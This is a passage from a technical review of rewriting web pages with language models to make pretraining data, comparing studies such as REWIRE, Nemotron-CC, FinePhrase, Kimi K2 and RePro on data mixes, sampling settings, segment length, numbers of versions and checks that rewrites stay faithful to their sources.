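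Adding rewrites also reduces repetition. Students trained only on original pages saw each page about four times, while those trained on equal parts originals and rewrites had twice as much distinct text and saw each page about twice. But more text from the same pool is not enough to explain the gain. Keeping the best fifth of the original pages instead of the best tenth lowered the 1B student's score to 28.2 and left the 3B student's level at 36.3. Students trained on original pages from a pool twice as large had more good pages to learn from, but the best mix with rewrites still beat them at every size, though by only 0.5 points at 1B.

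Rewrites still helped in longer runs, where the students repeated the original pages more often. The average rose by 2.4 points for a 1B student that would otherwise have trained on each page about ten times, and by 2.3 points for a 7B student that would otherwise have trained on each page about eight times.

### What the 82 percent figure means

Only about 18 percent of the best tenth of the rewrites came from pages in the best tenth of the originals. About 82 percent of the rewrites that the team mixed in therefore came from pages that DCLM's filter would have discarded.

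Most of the rewrites that passed the final filter came from discarded pages, largely because those pages make up nine tenths of the pool. If the team had picked rewrites at random, about 90 percent would have come from discarded pages. A page in the best tenth was about twice as likely as a discarded page to yield a rewrite that passed.

A page's quality score barely predicts the score of its rewrite, with a rank correlation of 0.18 across 10,000 pages. *RePro* (2025), which presents a way to train rewriter models, uses a different quality cut-off and puts the share from poorer pages at 42.5 percent for WRAP.

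The 82 percent figure also doesn't show how much of the benchmark gain came from discarded pages, because every mixed run included rewrites of good pages too. The classifier that approved the rewrites measures style, so a fluent guide to OneNote can pass even if its source contained no information.

### NVIDIA's test with four blends

Su and colleagues replaced four of eight copies of Nemotron-CC's high-quality pages with rewrites. In a similar test on low-quality pages, they replaced the originals with rewrites. The table shows the pair of blends from each test, with one model per blend.

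| Blend | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, including low-quality pages | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| The same, with low-quality pages rewritten | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| Eight copies of high-quality pages, fewer poor ones | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| The same, with rewrites in place of four copies | 56.7 | 53.6 |

The averages match the mean of nine of the ten tests in the paper's table, excluding WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. Including it reduces the gains from 1.5 to 1.35 points for low-quality pages and from 0.9 to 0.8 for high-quality ones.

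Rewriting low-quality pages helped most on CommonsenseQA, where the score rose from 36.9 to 41.6, and on the two sets of ARC science questions. Su and colleagues suggest that the drops on other tests, such as MMLU, may come from misinformation introduced by the rewriter model. However, they did not check the rewrites for errors, and a drop of 1.1 points between two single runs could be due to chance.

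The gains of 1.5 points for poor pages and 0.9 points for good pages don't show that poor pages benefit more from rewriting, because the two sets of rewrites replaced different text. Rewrites of poor pages replaced bad text, while rewrites of good pages replaced extra copies of good text, which is harder to improve on.

Of the blends in the second and third rows, the one with more good pages and fewer poor ones scored 1.8 points higher than the one with rewritten poor pages, and 6.3 points higher on MMLU. A developer with enough good text therefore gains more by leaving poor pages out than by rewriting them. This fits NVIDIA's later decision to leave low-quality pages out of training for *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

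### The Portuguese study

In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) concluded that rewriting amplifies good data and does little for poor data. They took two sets of 10 billion tokens from a Portuguese web corpus. Each page in the corpus has scores from 0 to 5 for educational and scientific value. Pages in the good set had at least one score above 2.5, and pages in the poor set had scores between 0.5 and 2.0. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote both sets in the four WRAP styles, which produced about 30 billion tokens per set.

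The team then continued training two existing models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), both trained mostly on English. Each run used either one of the original sets, repeated several times, or that set plus its rewrites. The table gives the highest average score over 44 Portuguese tests that each model reached during training.

| Training text | 7B student | 1.1B student |
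|---|---|---|
| Good pages | 38.5 | 13.7 |
| Good pages and their rewrites | 41.0 | 15.1 |
| Poor pages | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Poor pages and their rewrites | 35.8 | 13.8 |

Almeida and colleagues report that rewriting good pages raised the 7B student's score by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 points for poor pages. They measured this after 30 billion tokens, when the model trained on unrewritten good pages had already declined from its peak. Comparing peak scores instead reduces the gain for good pages to 2.5 points, which is still much larger than the gain for poor pages.

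The 1.1B results follow no clear pattern. The unrewritten poor pages tie for the best score, and the curves cross several times during training. Every condition had a single run, so some of these differences are probably noise.

The runs with rewrites also had about four times as many distinct tokens. The team acknowledges this but argues that rewriting should have helped both sets equally if fresh text were the main cause. This is only partly convincing, because a fresh version of a good page may well help more than a fresh version of a poor one.

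Rewriting did not always help, even when the original pages were good. The 7B student scored 48.2 on general knowledge after training on the unrewritten good pages and 44.8 when the mix included rewrites. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the rewriter distorted some facts. REWIRE's 7B student, by contrast, improved from 51.3 to 54.3 on a group of knowledge tests. REWIRE's rewriter was ten times larger, but the languages, templates and tests also differed, so its size may not explain the different results.

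### How the mix-in data explains much of the disagreement

The Portuguese study mixed rewrites of poor pages with the same poor pages, while REWIRE mixed them with the best tenth of the pool. Niklaus and colleagues tested how much the choice of original text matters by varying the source data and the mix-in data separately. All runs in the table used FineWeb pages, the Tutorial template and equal parts of rewritten and original text.

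| Source data | High-quality mix-in | Low-quality mix-in |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality pages | 14.30 | 13.61 |
| Low-quality pages | 12.99 | 9.63 |

Without any rewriting, the high-quality pages score 11.82 and the low-quality pages 8.83.

These six numbers reproduce both findings. Mixing each set with its own rewrites, as in the Portuguese study, adds 2.48 points for the good pages and only 0.80 for the poor pages. Adding rewrites of poor pages to good original text, as in REWIRE, gives a score 1.17 points higher than good original text alone. The findings can both be right because the Portuguese study measured what rewriting adds to a poor dataset, while REWIRE measured what rewritten poor pages add to a good one.

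NVIDIA's test of low-quality pages is also consistent with this. Low-quality pages make up only about 9 percent of the tokens that Su and colleagues sorted, so the rewrites of those pages were mixed with mostly better text.

When the mix-in text is high-quality, students trained on rewrites of good pages still score 1.31 points higher than those trained on rewrites of poor pages, a gap well beyond what chance would usually produce. Niklaus and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that source quality has minimal impact once the mix-in data is good. The table shows that the score drops sharply only when both the source pages and the mix-in text are poor.

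The 1.17-point gain also doesn't prove that the poor pages contributed much information, because the rewrites were tutorials and that format alone may have helped, as it does with good pages. Replacing half of the good text with unrewritten poor pages would be a better baseline. A run with tutorials written from topics alone would show whether the poor pages matter at all.

Almeida and colleagues' term "quality multiplier" doesn't fit all the results. Mixing DCLM with tutorials made from its own pages scored 13.69, no improvement on the 13.77 for DCLM alone. The same tutorials scored 14.77 when mixed with high-quality FineWeb pages instead, the best result among the source datasets compared. DCLM's filter already favours explanatory text, so tutorials may add little to it, while pages from a differently selected corpus add something new.

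The studies differ in more than their mix-in data. REWIRE drops nine tenths of its rewrites, while the Portuguese team and Niklaus and colleagues did not select theirs by quality. REWIRE also lets a 70-billion-parameter model add its own knowledge, which helps most when a page contains little. The studies also define "low quality" differently. Su and colleagues use it for the bottom of their ranking, while REWIRE applies it to anything outside the best tenth of a pool that had already passed a filter.

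### Training on rewritten text alone

If rewritten text is better than the original, a developer might want to drop the original altogether. Niklaus and colleagues tested this with their four new templates. They used high-quality FineWeb pages both as the source for the rewrites and as the data mixed in with them.

| Template | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 15.20 | 15.31 |
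| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding original text raised the average score by 1.1 to 2.0 points for three of the templates. For the Math template, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the rewritten text alone beat DCLM by 1.43 points. Original text is therefore not always necessary for a high average, at least in short runs.

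In other studies too, rewritten text alone was seldom the best choice. In REWIRE, students trained on the rewrites scored lower than students trained on the original pages, by 1.9 points for the 1B student and 4.5 points for the 3B student. Kang and colleagues found that training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on ordinary Common Crawl, although their original pages had not been filtered for quality.

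### What original text restores

Niklaus and colleagues attribute the benefit of mixing in original text mainly to everyday language understanding, which they measure with HellaSwag, PIQA (practical questions about physical objects) and WinoGrande. Doing so raised HellaSwag scores by 0.69 to 1.33 points for all four templates, and PIQA scores by 0.35 to 0.92.

But by the study's scores, these tests account for only 7 to 11 percent of the overall improvement for the FAQ, Table and Tutorial templates. For FAQ and Tutorial, reading comprehension accounts for about 60 percent. Adding original text raised the Tutorial student's score on SQuAD v2 from 33.88 to 45.49 and the FAQ student's from 40.95 to 50.20. For Table, the largest part of the improvement comes from the two table understanding tests. The Table student's score on WikiTableQuestions rose from 17.03 to 21.61, even though the original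 text presumably contained far fewer tables than the rewrites.

One plausible reason is that a student trained only on tutorials or lists of questions rarely sees long paragraphs of ordinary prose, and SQuAD v2 consists of questions about such paragraphs. If the Math student's word problems contain more continuous prose, this would also explain why it scores no lower on SQuAD v2 without original text (54.07) than with it (53.81). Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

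Mixing in original text can restore a skill only if a model can learn that skill from the text. Even models trained on original high-quality FineWeb pages score poorly on HellaSwag, so a developer who wants the model to handle everyday scenes has to mix in original pages that describe them.

Original pages also supply variety. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct pairs of neighbouring words in samples of equal length. Original web pages had the most, REWIRE's rewrites had slightly fewer, and three of NVIDIA's rewritten datasets had fewer still. Kang and colleagues also found that rephrasing slightly narrowed the vocabulary. But the data with the widest vocabulary did not produce the best model in their experiments, so variety of words explains at most part of the benefit of keeping original pages.

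### Model collapse as a reason for mixing

Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models, as errors accumulate and variety shrinks. Researchers usually study it over several generations, but some theoretical work predicts harm from a single round. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that the effect persists even when synthetic text makes up a small fraction of the data. Nguyen and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues cite collapse as a reason to keep original text in the mix.

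Kang and colleagues dispute that the prediction holds for rephrased text. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens and saw no such decline from a single round of training on rephrased pages. They point out that the theory relies on simplified models and that the supporting language experiments were small. One used a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories.

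Their results were worse for textbook-style chapters that a model had written from keywords. Training only on these chapters gave a clearly higher loss than training on web text, especially with small data budgets. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) reports a similar decline when a 237-million-parameter model trained on growing shares of Cosmopedia, another set of generated text. The average score over six tests fell from 33.59 with 25 percent synthetic text to 32.68 with only synthetic text, a small drop given the uncertainty of each test.

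The difference is probably that rephrased text gets its variety from the source pages. REWIRE's guide to OneNote is closer to a generated chapter, so a method that relies heavily on the rewriter's knowledge may carry more of the risk.

These experiments cover only one round of rewriting and training. They do not test what happens when a developer trains a model on rewrites, uses that model to rewrite more pages, and trains the next model on those. Keeping original text in each mix is a sensible precaution against model collapse over repeated rounds, but the benefits measured in a single round are not evidence that collapse would have occurred without it.

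### How large a share to rewrite

Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewritten text from 10 to 90 percent. Every mix beat the DCLM baseline of 13.8, and scores peaked at about 16.8 with 60 to 80 percent rewritten text. They consider their usual half-and-half mix part of the same plateau. On this evidence, the exact share matters little as long as the mix contains a substantial amount of both original and rewritten text.

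Kang and colleagues recommend that rephrased text make up about 30 percent of the training data. When the data budget was large, their models trained on one-third rephrased text reached the same validation loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on Common Crawl alone. The team then trained about 400 smaller models to pin down the best share. It stayed near 30 percent for encyclopedia-like prose, but for questions and answers it fell from about 50 percent to about 30 percent as models and data budgets grew.

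The 30 percent figure is less precise than it looks. The shares the paper lists for this search include 20 and 50 percent but nothing between them, so the best value could lie anywhere in that gap. The main experiments did include 33 percent, but for rephrased text, 67 percent performed about equally well. It was slightly better with more data and slightly worse with larger models.

The choice of measure probably explains much of the remaining difference. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text from 14 parts of the Pile and from Wikipedia, and training on a lot of ordinary prose helps with that. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made mostly of questions, and their best templates produce questions and answers. A high share of rewritten text should therefore look better on the second measure, even if both teams had trained identical models. Kang and colleagues also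 used unfiltered pages, different templates and a larger rewriter model.

REWIRE shows that the best share of rewritten text can depend on the measure, even within one study. For the 3B student, 40 percent rewritten text gave a better average over the 22 tests than 50 percent (37.5 against 36.4). On MMLU, 50 percent did better (28.5 against 27.4), and rewritten text alone did as well as the equal mix (28.6). All three MMLU scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so their ranking is uncertain, but it matches what the difference between the other two studies would suggest.

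The best share of rewritten text also depends on how much good original text a developer has. In a short experiment, each rewritten token replaces original text that the student has not yet seen. In a run of many trillions of tokens, it may replace the fifth or tenth copy of a page, which helps the student much less. A developer planning such a run therefore has reason to use more rewritten text than worked best in a short experiment. However, Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerate rewritten text less well, which is a reason to use less.

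## Setting temperature, segment length and the number of versions

The same template, rewriter model and source pages can still produce different training text, because developers also choose how much randomness to allow in the rewriter's word choices, how much of a page to send at once, and how many times to rewrite each page. They have published much less evidence on these settings than on templates or models.

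### How temperature and top-p work

At each step, the rewriter model computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, with the temperature T as a divisor:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, tokens are sampled with the model's original probabilities. A lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and a higher temperature does the opposite. To apply a temperature, software raises each original probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the probabilities before rescaling. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software handles that setting separately by always picking the most likely token.

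Top-p then shortens the list of candidates. The program sorts the tokens from most to least likely and keeps the first k, where k is the smallest number for which

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≥ top-p

It discards the rest and divides each remaining probability by their sum. Software usually applies the temperature first, as in the following example.

Suppose the rewriter model has just written "Vinegar" and has four candidates for the next word.

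| Next word | Model's own probability | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| removes | 0.50 | 0.526 | 0.735 |
| dissolves | 0.30 | 0.316 | 0.265 |
| may | 0.15 | 0.158 | 0 |
| reportedly | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the first two words have a combined probability of only 0.80, which is below the cutoff, so the program also keeps "may", bringing the total to 0.95. It drops "reportedly" and divides the other three probabilities by 0.95. The last column uses the Nemotron-CC settings. Their temperature of 0.5 means squaring the original probabilities, which gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and then rescaling them to 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007. The first two now add up to 0.932, which is above the cutoff, so the program drops "may" as well.

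### What happens to rarer wordings

Suppose this same choice came up on a million pages. At temperature 1 without top-p, the model would write "may" about 150,000 times and "reportedly" about 50,000 times. With the Nemotron-CC settings it would write neither, and it would write "removes" 735,000 times instead of 500,000. The student model would therefore never be trained on either cautious word in this position, although together they had a one in five chance of being chosen. A reviewer who read a few outputs would notice nothing wrong, because each sentence is acceptable by itself.

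For example, when there are only two candidate tokens, a top-p of 0.9 at temperature 1 eliminates the less likely one if its probability is 10 percent or less. At temperature 0.5 that threshold rises to 25 percent, because squaring and rescaling the probabilities turns 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.1. With the Nemotron-CC settings, the model therefore always picks a token that is at least three times as likely as its only alternative. This can also worsen template collapse, since an opening that was already much likelier than the others becomes the only one the model can write.

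In real rewriting, the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, many of them parts of words, and their probabilities depend on the page. A forum post full of "my sister says" may make "reportedly" the most likely word, so a word that disappears from one page's rewrite can still appear in another's. The model can also express the same doubt later in the sentence, as in "Vinegar removes limescale, according to one user". Each token changes the probabilities of those that follow, so the calculation for one word does not show how uniform whole texts will be.

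### Which settings developers report

Su and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9 for Nemotron-CC, and NVIDIA gives the same values in its current documentation. The *RePro* team used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, and attributes this choice to REWIRE. The rephrasing experiments in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* also used a temperature of 1.

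Two other projects chose values in between. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), one model decides which clean-up and rewriting steps a page needs, and other models carry them out. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) adapts a WRAP template to hospital notes, so its settings were not used on web text. The last column shows how many of the four words in the example could still be chosen at each project's temperature and top-p.

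| Pipeline | Temperature | Top-p | Words left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| DataOrchestra, rewriting steps | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Clinical notes | 0.75 | 0.9 | 3 |
| REWIRE (according to RePro) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| RePro | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Megadocs | 1.0 | Not given with the temperature | 4 if top-p is off |

The DataOrchestra team set the temperature to 0 for the step that only removes noise, which makes sense because deleting a menu requires no variety. For the rewriting steps, the team also limited the choice to the 20 most likely tokens and set a presence penalty of 1.5. In common software, this penalty subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already in the output, which divides the token's weight by about 4.5 at temperature 1 and by more at lower temperatures. The penalty discourages repetition but also pushes the model towards synonyms, even for technical terms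 that should stay the same throughout a text.

Other developers leave temperature and top-p out of their main descriptions. Maini and colleagues give only the prompt and the length limit when explaining how WRAP generates text. Niklaus and colleagues list the student model's training settings in their experimental setup but not the rewriter's sampling settings, although they have released the pipeline code, which should contain them. Moonshot AI gives neither value in its account of rephrasing for Kimi K2.

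### Whether the settings affect the student model

The appendix of *RePro* reports what appears to be the only published test that varies these settings in rephrasing and then trains a student model. The team had Qwen3-4B rewrite web pages under three combinations of settings, kept the 10% of rewrites that a quality classifier scored highest, and mixed them with an equal amount of original text. Each student had 400 million parameters. Scores run from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

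| Settings | Reading comprehension | Language understanding | Average of 22 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 7.08 | 25.24 | 19.74 |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 5.08 | 26.76 | 19.85 |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.96 | 4.18 | 27.23 | 20.04 |

In the four-word example, the first combination would leave two possible words and the last would leave all four. The average rises slightly as the settings loosen, and the team suggests that more varied text may explain the best result, but the averages differ by at most 0.3 points. Training the rewriter with reinforcement learning, which is RePro's actual method, raised the average to 21.66.

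Even the 0.3 points are uncertain. The team measured variation between seeds only for three models trained on original text, where the standard deviation of the average was 0.025 points, which doesn't include variation from regenerating the rewrites. The lowest temperature was also best for reading and worst for language understanding. This could mean the settings change which skills a student learns, but there is only one run per combination.

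The quality filter may have hidden part of the effect, because it removed nine tenths of the rewrites before the student model was trained. The test also covers only one rewriter and one template, and does not include Nemotron-CC's temperature of 0.5. Temperature experiments in chat or programming cannot provide the missing evidence, since they usually measure the quality of individual answers and not what a student model learns from millions of them.

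### How much of a page to send at once

The WRAP and Nemotron-CC teams limited input length to avoid losing detail, but neither gives figures for the loss. The megadocs experiments offer some indirect support for limiting it. In those experiments, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote whole web documents, averaging 1,243 tokens, as Wikipedia articles averaging 708 tokens, or 57 percent of the original length. Nemotron-CC's Wikipedia-style output, made from segments of at most 512 tokens, came to 83 percent of the source text.

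The comparison is rough because the pages, models and prompts differ. The megadocs team also capped each output at 1,024 tokens, so the longest documents could not keep their full length. A developer who rewrites whole documents has to set the output limit high enough to fit them. The researchers in the clinical study raised the limit with the length of the note, from 1,000 tokens for the shortest to 10,000 for the longest.

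Shorter segments preserve more detail but remove context. Under WRAP's limit, a 6,000-token page becomes 20 segments. Suppose an article introduces a list with "Opponents of the scheme make the following claims" and the page is split in the middle of the list. The rewriter model receives the second half with no sign that the claims are the opponents'. Even if it rewrites the segment accurately, it may present those claims as fact.

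Very short segments cause a different problem, because they give the model almost nothing to paraphrase and it may invent something. NVIDIA sets the minimum segment length at 5 tokens for the Wikipedia-style template and 10 for Distill, compared with 30 for the other three. A 5-token segment may be just a heading or a leftover last line.

NVIDIA's procedure rejoins the rewritten segments of a page only for the Wikipedia-style template. With Distill, a long page becomes several separate training texts, so the student model cannot learn how the parts connect, even if each part is accurate.

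### How Kimi K2's developers rewrite long documents

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a way to use short segments without losing all the context. The team at Moonshot AI applied it to text rich in factual knowledge.

A program splits a long document into pieces, which are 256 tokens long in the team's diagram. The rewriter model then rewrites the pieces in order, with context from the document alongside each one, and the program joins the results into one passage. The diagram shows a full output of 4,096 tokens, which would take 16 steps if each rewritten piece kept its length. The team says it works in pieces because language models tend to stop well short of the length needed to rewrite a long document in full.

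Given the earlier text, the model can work out who "she" refers to or whose claims a list contains. The team does not specify whether this context is the original text, the rewritten text so far, or both. If it includes the rewritten text, a mistake in one piece can affect every later one. The model also has to rewrite the pieces of a document in order, whereas it can rewrite independent segments at the same time. The team published no comparison between this method and independent segments, so the method's benefit for the student is unknown.

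### Rewriting a page several times

A developer can obtain several versions of a page by using different templates, as Nemotron-CC and FinePhrase do, or by sampling one template repeatedly. With repeated sampling, temperature and top-p affect how much the versions differ. In the example with four words, two versions would have the same word 40 percent of the time at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and 61 percent of the time with the Nemotron-CC settings. If there were ten such choices and they were independent, the versions would match on all ten about once in 9,000 cases under the first settings and once in 140 under the second. Because Nemotron-CC uses different templates, a low temperature reduces its variety less than it would for a developer who samples one template 32 times.

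A new version also takes more compute than another pass over the original. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) count 2 operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes, and 6 for each token it trains on. If the rewriter and the student are the same size, reading a token, rewriting it and training on the result takes 10 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on the original again. But with a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters and a student of 22 billion, rewriting adds only about 5 percent to the training compute.

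The Kimi Team used Wikipedia text and an early checkpoint of Kimi K2 to compare training on new versions of a text with repeating the same version. In each case, the team trained the model on roughly ten passes' worth of text and then tested it on SimpleQA.

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39 |
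| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94 |

The first rewritten version accounts for 3.63 of the 5.18 points gained, and the other nine together add 1.55. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewriting the text once, even though the model then read that same rewrite ten times. Producing ten versions takes ten times as much rewriting as producing one, and it is unclear how reliable the smaller gain is without repeated runs. The team reports similarly encouraging results on other large collections of factual text, but rephrased each collection at most twice.

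### When more versions stop helping

The megadocs experiments used even more versions, with up to 32 Wikipedia-style rewrites of each document. The team trained models with 300 million parameters on 164,000 web documents (about 200 million tokens) and their rewrites. Validation loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 without rewrites to 3.41 with 32, and had nearly stopped falling by then. A model trained only on original text would need an estimated 1.48 times as much of it to reach the same loss.

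The researchers retuned the training settings for each number of versions, including the share of rewritten text and the number of passes over the originals. They do not expect the loss to keep falling if a developer adds versions to one pool without this tuning.

When the team placed all 32 rewrites of a document one after another, followed by the original, the estimated saving rose from 1.48 to 1.64 times. A developer who shuffles the versions among millions of other texts loses this benefit. In a test with eight versions, placing the original last worked slightly better than placing it first. The researchers suspect that a student model learns more by predicting a detailed text from vaguer versions than the other way round. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that student models retained fewer facts when the source articles came before the questions.

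Roberts and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale, with 5 billion tokens of educational web text and students of up to 3 billion parameters. The rewriter was the same size as the student and had trained on the same text, plus a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 documents to teach it the task. The researchers increased the total compute, including the compute used for rewriting, from the equivalent of 3 passes over the original text to 24.

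For the largest student, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 percent at the smallest budget to 71 percent at the largest. If rewrites are as long as their sources and the student trains on each one once, the smallest budget covers 2.4 passes over the originals and about a third of a rewritten version per page, while the largest covers 4.8 passes and about 11.5 versions. The number of versions grew roughly thirtyfold, while the number of passes doubled, ending close to the four passes after which repeated text loses much of its value. The 3-billion-parameter student trained only on repeated originals got worse beyond 3 passes.

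The point at which rewriting becomes worthwhile depends on the skill. The researchers measured how well the largest student model predicted correct answers. Some rewritten text helped at every budget in mathematics and programming, but for general questions, repeating the original text was better up to the equivalent of 6 passes.

These results suggest that a developer with very little text can benefit from about a dozen versions of each page, and that the gains flatten around 32. Neither figure is a general limit, because both studies used small models and far less text than a production run. Roberts and colleagues also spread their versions over four templates, while the megadocs team used one.

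Larger students may respond differently. According to Roberts and colleagues, Qin and colleagues projected in 2026 that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues counter with their own 22-billion-parameter model, which trained on 32 percent rewritten text. It averaged 0.983 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, across 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.061 for a model trained only on originals. But a third of that gain comes from a single collection of program code, a kind of text that the rewriting model had been trained on and the original pages mostly lacked. On two samples from the C4 web corpus, the model with rewritten text did very slightly worse. The run shows that rewriting can help a model of this size. But because it combined FinePhrase's tables, tutorials and other formats with plentiful original text, it does not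 test whether such a model benefits from repeated paraphrases of the same page.

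## Checking that the rewritten text says what the page said

A rewriter model can introduce new errors with each extra version of a page, and benchmark scores may not reveal them. In the FinePhrase study, training on SmolLM2's rewrites produced the best scores even though the model got more than 40 percent of its equations wrong. Checking whether a rewrite is faithful requires comparing it with the original page.

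A rewrite can add facts that aren't on the page, leave content out, or alter facts, for example by changing a number or dropping a "not". It can also keep the facts but change the tone or stance, presenting them with more confidence, warmth or distance than the writer did. Looking up each of the rewrite's claims on the page will reveal additions but not omissions. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the page and look for its content in the rewrite.

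### One page in four formats

Niklaus and colleagues print SmolLM2's rewrites of the page about the architect Paul Revere Williams in all four formats, but not the page itself. The source is very probably a report by the American network NPR, because the FAQ rewrite opens with a headline that also appears on a copy of that report from the Missouri radio station KBIA, *A Trailblazing Black Architect Who Helped Shape L.A* (2012). The text may have changed since the crawl in May 2013.

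| Subject | NPR report, current copy | Math | FAQ | Table | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Some 2,500, most in and around Los Angeles | More than 2,500, some 2,000 of them in Los Angeles | Over 2,500 | – | – |
| American Institute of Architects | First Black member in 1923, first Black fellow in 1957 | First Black member in 1923 | First Black member by "early 1923", "first Black Fellowship" in 1957 | – | Same as the report |
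| Licence | – | – | One of the first licensed Black architects | – | – |
| Ellen DeGeneres | Lived in a Williams house | – | – | Client | Client |
| Racism | Barred by law from living in some areas where he designed homes | – | White neighbourhoods "closed to people of color" | – | "Challenges" |

The clearest error is in the client lists. According to KBIA, DeGeneres and Andy Garcia lived in Williams houses "in recent years", and Bill Cosby bought one that dated from 1932. The Table rewrite lists all three as the architect's clients, and the Tutorial rewrite lists DeGeneres as one. KBIA's report mentions real clients such as Frank Sinatra shortly before these later residents, so the rewriter model presumably merged the two groups.

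SmolLM2 may have invented the figure of 2,000 buildings in Los Angeles, or the 2013 version of the page may have contained it. Checking this requires the crawled text, which a reader could extract from Common Crawl's public archives.

The claim about Williams's licence is also missing from the report, but it may be true. Michigan Public (2020) calls him the first licensed Black architect west of the Mississippi. LA Conservancy's *Paul R. Williams*, however, credits him with more than 3,000 structures, so a rewrite that faithfully repeats "some 2,500" may be wrong. A rewrite can therefore pass a check for fidelity to its page and fail a check for truth, or the reverse.

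The rewrites also lose much of the report's account of racism. Williams taught himself to draw upside down so that white clients would not have to sit next to him. He toured building sites with his hands behind his back because he was not sure everyone would want to shake a Black man's hand. Neither habit appears in any of the four rewrites. The FAQ version reduces the legal bans to "issues of racism and discriminatory practices", and the Table version leaves out race altogether. The remaining content is mostly accurate, but it describes Williams's success with few of the obstacles he faced.

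### What an embedding comparison can miss

For WRAP, Maini and colleagues compared source and rewritten text by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

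A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. The measure works well for finding a rewrite that is about a different subject, but is much less suited to finding one wrong word.

A simplified calculation shows why embedding similarity can miss a changed fact. Suppose an embedding is the average of one vector of length 1 for each token, and the average for a 100-token text has length 0.5. Replacing one token moves the average by at most 2/100, or 0.02, so the cosine between the old and new averages is at least √(1 − (0.02/0.5)²), or about 0.999. Changing "suitable for aluminium kettles" to "unsuitable", or 43,000 deaths to 34,000, would barely lower the score. In real embedding models, a changed word also affects the vectors of the words around it, so the shift can be larger, but a whole-text comparison still reduces all the facts to one number. An accurate paraphrase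 that replaces dozens of words may well score lower than a copy with one false figure.

WRAP's comparison therefore supports the claim that the rewrites stayed on topic, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that rephrasing is "information maintaining". Maini and colleagues give this property as the reason WRAP can draw on the variety of the web instead of relying on a model for information.

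Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text in Nemotron-CC was accurate or faithful to the original pages. The FinePhrase audits examine openings, digits, equations and test questions, but they also do not compare the claims in a rewrite with those on its source page.

### How RePro rewards a faithful rewrite

In October 2025, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released *RePro*, which trains the rewriter model itself to stay faithful to the original page. They started with Qwen3-4B and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

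The training set consisted of 41,000 web pages. For each page *x*, the model wrote eight versions, and each version *x′* received a reward made up of four parts:

r = 3 × [DataMan(x′) − DataMan(x)] + B + S + L

DataMan is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that grades a text on 13 criteria, such as coherence and topic focus, and also gives an overall grade of up to 5. The quality reward is the gain in the overall grade. The other parts are the faithfulness rewards, and each is either 0 or 1:

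- B is 1 if the version's BERTScore against the page is at least 0.65. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, matching each token with the most similar one in the other text and averaging the similarities.
- S is 1 if a second copy of Qwen3-4B judges that the version has kept the page's structure, such as its lists, paragraphs or code blocks.
- L is 1 if the version is no more than 1.25 times as long as the page.

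The training program then subtracts the average reward of the eight versions from each version's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages that version. If all eight versions of a page earn the same reward, the page provides no training signal.

None of the four parts checks facts. BERTScore shares the weakness of whole-text embeddings, though in a milder form, because a wrong number is still matched with a similar number. Its threshold of 0.65 is not demanding, since the team chose it because about two thirds of ordinary prompted rewrites already reached it. The structure judge is told to ignore meaning, and one of its worked examples accepts a record in which "Alice" has become "A." because both versions are in the same data format. The length reward penalises only growth, so a version that omits half the page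 can still earn it.

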